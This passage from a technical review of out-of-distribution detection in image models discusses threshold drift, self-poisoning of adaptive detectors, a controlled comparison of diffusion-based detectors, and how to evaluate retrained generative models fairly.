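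*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested detection thresholds on features from image, text and document encoders. Thresholds set on in-distribution training data for a 10% false positive rate gave 19.4% on in-distribution test data, while thresholds set on held-out test data gave 10.0%. Some of the excess may come from calibrating on training data rather than from real drift, since an encoder can produce different features for examples it was trained on.

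Detectors that respond to changes in image quality are especially vulnerable to drift. SITN separated JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 0.97. If a camera's software started compressing images more heavily, SITN might flag most of them, even though their subjects had not changed.

Continually updating the reference bank with new inputs, an obvious remedy, can make detection worse. Some adaptive detectors also keep a bank of suspected OOD examples and flag inputs that resemble them. An ID example that enters this bank by mistake makes similar ID inputs look suspicious, so more of them enter. In Balachandran's experiments, more than 90% of this bank came to be ID examples when OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. The AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Updating a bank of ID examples lowered it by only 0.026.

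Balachandran prevents this feedback by comparing each candidate with a fixed set of ID examples before it can enter the bank. To handle drift, he resets the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs and a cautious estimate of how many are OOD. This kept the average false positive rate at 4.2%, below the 10% limit, but the detector caught only about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as one with an ideal threshold.

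Without labels, a detector sometimes has to miss OOD inputs to keep false positives low. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ID inputs. Together with 95 of the 950 ID inputs, they make 145 unusual inputs. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 inputs are ID, but drift has made 145 of them unusual in the same way. A detector without labels can't distinguish the two situations. To keep false positives at 10% in the second situation, it can flag at most 100 of the 145, so in the first it will catch at most about 69% of the OOD inputs.

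Human labels can distinguish the two cases. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to update both the score and the threshold while controlling the false positive rate. Its guarantee assumes that the OOD distribution does not change, and the paper leaves changes such as those in noise or resolution to future work.

A simpler option is to have people check a new set of in-distribution images from time to time and recompute the threshold. Scoring 5,000 images at 0.1 seconds each takes about eight minutes, so most of the work is in checking them.

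## How can fixed and retrained models be compared fairly?

A published AUROC depends on the checkpoint, noise levels and image preparation as well as on the detector. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) holds the other conditions fixed to compare only the detectors. It is the most tightly controlled comparison of diffusion detectors discussed so far.

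### One checkpoint for every detector

In the protocol, every detector uses the same trained network, image preparation and data split. The main experiment uses two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One comes from the improved-diffusion family, which has a fixed list of noise levels, and the other from the EDM family, which accepts any noise level.

"Step 100" can mean different amounts of noise in two models, so the protocol puts all of them on a common scale. If the noisy image is $x_\lambda = a x + b z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise, the noise level is

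$$\lambda = \log \frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

At $\lambda = 5$, for example, $b$ is about 8% of $a$, so the noise is weak. The protocol also includes a count of the network evaluations each detector needs per image.

CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serve as the ID data. For each one, the OOD data are the other two datasets, plus CIFAR-100 and a collection of textures, which makes 12 pairs.

The same paper introduces a detector, canonical feature snapshots (CFS), that uses a single evaluation:

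1. Add noise at $\lambda = 5$ and run the network once.
2. Record the output of one block deep in the encoder, the half of the network that reduces the image to coarse features, and one block late in the decoder, the half that rebuilds it.
3. For each channel of each block, compute the mean and standard deviation over all image positions. This gives a vector $z$ with $D$ entries per block.
4. Compare each entry with its mean $\mu_j$ and variance $v_j$ over ID images, and average the results over both blocks:

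$$s(x) = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{v_j}$$

Suppose an entry averages 2 over ID images, with a variance of 0.25. A test image with a value of either 1 or 3 adds 4 to the sum, while a typical ID image adds about 1, so the score counts deviations in both directions. CFS chooses its blocks using only ID data, by looking for activations that differ a lot between images but change little when the same image gets new noise.

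The table shows average AUROCs over the 12 pairs, including a repeat of the experiment with networks trained on CelebA.

| Detector | Evaluations | CIFAR-10 network, improved | CIFAR-10 network, EDM | CelebA network, improved | CelebA network, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Multiscale score matching | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
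| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| Graham's reconstruction | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |

CFS is also the fastest. With the improved-diffusion network on a laptop graphics processor, it took 3.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 19.7 for DiffPath and 725 for reconstruction. It needs little calibration data, since 100 ID images gave almost the same average as the full set.

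DiffPath's published average on these 12 pairs is 0.931, far above its results here. Several conditions differ, including the checkpoint, noise levels and code. The published figure comes from a network trained on CelebA, but the reruns with CelebA networks reached only 0.829 and 0.776, so the training data can't explain the whole gap. The code may matter because the rerun reduces each of the network's predictions to a single number before measuring how it changes along the path. A prediction that changes direction but keeps its size can then count as unchanged, although DiffPath's original statistic would register the change.

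The reconstruction baseline is also at a disadvantage because the rerun flags only large errors, while CFS can use a difference in either direction. On CelebA against SVHN, the baseline's AUROCs with the CIFAR-10 networks were 0.059 and 0.035. Values this close to zero mean that reconstruction error separates the two datasets very well, but that the out-of-distribution images have the smaller errors. Part of CFS's lead therefore comes from comparing a two-sided score with a one-sided one.

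A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It uses U-ViT, a diffusion model built from transformer blocks, and each detector uses one model evaluation at the same noise level. The reconstruction baseline fits a density to the errors on ID data, so it can flag unusually low errors as well as unusually high ones. Reconstruction averaged 0.778, and activations from a late block averaged 0.891. This gap is much smaller than the one in the main experiment, but it is better evidence that internal activations are more informative than the network's output.

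The study is also limited because the same researchers designed the protocol and the winning detector, although they also developed GEPC, which did poorly. They used common settings for the baselines instead of tuning each one for its best performance. They left out EigenScore and SCOPED because they could not get suitable reruns. The study also omits DUO, another detector that uses internal activations.

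The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on the ID dataset in only four of the 12 pairs. In the other eight, the ID images serve only as reference data. On the four pairs, CFS averaged 0.745 and 0.765 with the two networks, while DiffPath averaged 0.62 with each.

All the detectors in this study are plug-and-play. The study changes the score while keeping the model fixed, as Kim and Yoon's ten-pair table does for a single flow. Measuring the effect of retraining requires using the same score on models trained in different ways.

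### What can make retraining look better than it is

Papers on retraining often change the detection score along with the model, and the score alone can make a large difference. Averaged over Chen and colleagues' 92 dataset pairs, plain likelihood from an ordinary RealNVP had an AUROC of 0.692, while a two-sided test on the same likelihoods had 0.897. That test ranks each input's likelihood among the training likelihoods and flags both extremes. If a study retrained RealNVP, switched to a two-sided score and reported a gain of 0.2 over plain likelihood, none of that gain could be attributed to retraining.

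With RealNVP, the norm of the likelihood's gradient had an average AUROC of 0.243, so the direction Chen and colleagues chose was wrong on more than half of the pairs. Reversing it on every pair would have given 0.757. Chali and colleagues' study of the same score lacks a two-sided control, and this result makes that omission more important.

The choice of dataset pairs can have an even larger effect. Chen and colleagues note that earlier papers tested between one and ten pairs. With a model trained on CelebA, likelihood scored 0.98 against LSUN but 0.02 against SVHN, so it would seem to need no repair if only the first pair were tested and seem useless if only the second were. Testing each pair in both directions, as Li and colleagues did for Resultant, makes the selection less likely to mislead.

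Some OOD datasets are also too easy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods for classifiers, excludes popular resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because visible artefacts make their images trivial to detect.

An average AUROC can hide a pair of datasets on which the detector does worse than chance. DiffPath's average of 0.778 in the controlled study includes an AUROC of 0.371 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Rouzoumka and colleagues try to expose such failures by taking the lowest AUROC for each ID dataset and averaging the three results, but this average can hide them too. For CFS with the EDM network trained on CIFAR-10, the three lowest values are 0.468, 0.989 and 0.986, which average 0.814. The single lowest AUROC, 0.468, shows the failure more clearly.

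Tuning with OOD data can also bias the comparison. In their critique of classifier-based detectors, Li and colleagues reduced a classifier's features to the directions that best separated ID images from a particular OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Retraining has more settings to tune, such as the penalty weight and the number of epochs, than most fixed detectors do. Suppose a researcher trains ten versions of a flow with different penalty weights, and the weight has no real effect on detection. If the AUROC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of the ten will be about 0.046 above the average, an advantage that a single ordinary flow doesn't have.

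Zhang and colleagues tune on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test data. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't remove all the advantage. For CIFAR-10, the validation images come from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, and other TinyImageNet classes are in the test data, so tuning still gives a method some information about one of its test datasets.

Comparisons between models of different sizes or families are also hard to interpret. GEPC scored 0.584 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the improved-diffusion network and 0.917 with the EDM network, using the same training dataset and detector. If the EDM network had also come with a new loss, readers could easily have credited the loss for the higher score. Among classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found that the two best post-hoc scores for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did much worse on transformers.

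Repeating an evaluation on the same trained networks doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Rouzoumka and colleagues repeated theirs with different random seeds but the same trained networks, and found standard deviations below 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier three times and found a standard deviation of 0.024 for Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD data, which is larger than many improvements that papers report.

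### What a shared benchmark found for classifiers

For classifiers, OpenOOD v1.5 compares plug-and-play methods, which it calls "post-hoc", with training-time methods on the same data.

On CIFAR-10, training-time methods scored highest. On near-OOD data, the best post-hoc method, k-NN, scored 0.906, while RotPred, which also trains the classifier to recognise how an image is rotated, scored 0.927 and outlier exposure scored 0.948. But on CIFAR-100, another small dataset, RotPred scored only 0.764 on near-OOD data, below the 0.803 obtained by using the ordinary classifier's highest class probability.

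On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, post-hoc methods scored highest. The best was ASH, which modifies a classifier's activations when it processes an image, with scores of 0.782 on near-OOD data and 0.957 on far-OOD data. Among methods that change the loss without using outliers, the best near-OOD score was 0.765, and the best far-OOD score, from a different method, was 0.922.

Outlier exposure mainly helped detect OOD data similar to the outliers used in training. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, it scored 0.883 on near-OOD data, which included TinyImageNet photographs resembling those outliers. On far-OOD data it scored 0.814, slightly below the 0.824 that k-NN scored with an ordinary classifier.

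The effect of retraining also depended on the score. AugMix, a training technique not designed for OOD detection, mixes randomly altered copies of each image. On ImageNet near-OOD data, it raised the AUROC of the highest class probability by 0.015, from 0.760 to 0.775, and that of ASH by 0.040, from 0.782 to 0.822. A study using only one of these scores would have missed this difference.

The original benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), concluded that methods requiring training generally do not outperform methods that only change inference. Zhang and colleagues revised this conclusion for small datasets after using three training runs instead of one and keeping the outlier classes used in training out of the test data.

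These results don't transfer directly to generative models, which OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out. Zhang and colleagues considered them less competitive than classifiers and unproven on ImageNet. More recent results partly support this. On the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-200, the version of CFS that reads only the decoder scored 0.655 and 0.536, while detection using an ordinary classifier's highest class probability averaged 0.833. The comparison is rough because CFS used a network for 64 × 64 images, while the classifier had class labels and larger images.

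Li and colleagues point out that classifier scores also differ in what they measure, which is how uncertain the classifier is about the label or how unusual its features are. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to learn what separates cats from dogs. A new loss can help a classifier by making it learn such features, but a generative model already has to model the whole image, and its typical problem is likelihood inversion.

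The ImageNet result is weak evidence against retraining, even for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used published checkpoints where they could and otherwise fine-tuned a pretrained classifier for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. They report one run per method and left out some training-time methods that required too much compute. Longer training from scratch might have produced a different ranking.

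OpenOOD also measures how retraining affects classification accuracy. Most retraining methods lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but CSI, a contrastive learning method, lowered it from 77% to 62% on CIFAR-100. For a generative model, the corresponding side effects would be worse likelihood and sample quality.

A comparison has to define OOD data in advance because studies define it differently. Another test in OpenOOD v1.5 counts corrupted or restyled images of the original classes as ID. Including them lowered the AUROC of the highest class probability from 0.760 to 0.608 on ImageNet near-OOD data. But many studies of flows count blurred photographs as OOD, so retraining that made a flow more sensitive to blur would look like an improvement in those studies and a failure in this test.

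### A matched experiment

A fair test of a new objective compares two models with the same architecture, ID data, and number of training steps, one trained with the ordinary loss and the other with the new loss. If the new method fine-tunes an existing checkpoint, the ordinary model should get the same number of extra steps with the ordinary loss, since otherwise extra training could explain the gain. If the method uses outliers, another comparison should give the fixed model access to them too, for instance through a background model.

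The researcher then reads both models with the same scores: likelihood and approximate mass, each with a one-sided and a two-sided test. A simple calculation shows why both tests are necessary. Suppose the scores of ID and OOD inputs follow two normal distributions with equal spread, and the one-sided AUROC is $A$. A two-sided test that measures the distance from the ID mean then has an AUROC of

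$$A^2 + (1 - A)^2$$

If the ID scores have a mean of zero, an OOD score $Y$ is further from that mean than an ID score $X$ when $Y - X$ and $Y + X$ have the same sign. Each is positive with probability $A$, and they are independent if the ID and OOD scores have equal spreads. Both are therefore positive with probability $A^2$ and both negative with probability $(1-A)^2$.

The formula fits published results quite well. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.064 for likelihood and 0.870 for the two-sided typicality test. The formula predicts 0.880 for the typicality test.

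Suppose the ordinary model has a one-sided AUROC of 0.06, so its two-sided AUROC is 0.89. The table shows three possible results for the retrained model.

| Result of retraining | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Order reversed, separation unchanged | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Separation increased | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Scores moved closer together | 0.60 | 0.52 |

If only one-sided results were reported, all three would look like improvements on 0.06. But in the last case, retraining has moved the OOD scores into the ID range, which removes most of the information a two-sided test could have used.

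Retraining that only reverses the order still offers a small advantage if the new direction holds for OOD data in general. A one-sided test on the retrained model then gives an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for a two-sided test on the ordinary model. If the retrained model has a one-sided AUROC of 0.10 on another pair, the user needs a two-sided test again and loses this advantage. The results should therefore include the AUROC on the worst pair, and cover several ID datasets, both directions of each pair and some near-OOD data.

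Detecting a moderate difference between objectives takes several training runs of each. With a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs and five runs per objective, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.019, so an improvement of less than about 0.04 could easily be chance. With one run each, the standard error would be 0.042. Five runs for each of two objectives on three ID datasets would require training 30 models. This would take 600 hours if each model took 20 hours, as Bomatter and colleagues' flows did, not counting any tuning of the penalty weight.

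Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiments with an outlier loss for Glow already follow much of this design. Adding two-sided tests and reporting the exposed models' likelihoods on held-out ID images would answer most of the remaining questions.

The matched experiment should report those held-out likelihoods in bits per dimension, the training time, and the time per test input. It should also measure the quality of generated images, for example with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images. If retraining improves detection on the worst pair without affecting likelihood or sample quality, one model can both generate images and detect OOD inputs. If detection improves but sample quality gets worse, someone who needs both has to keep two models. If the ordinary model with a two-sided score does just as well on the worst pair, the new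 objective has not improved detection.
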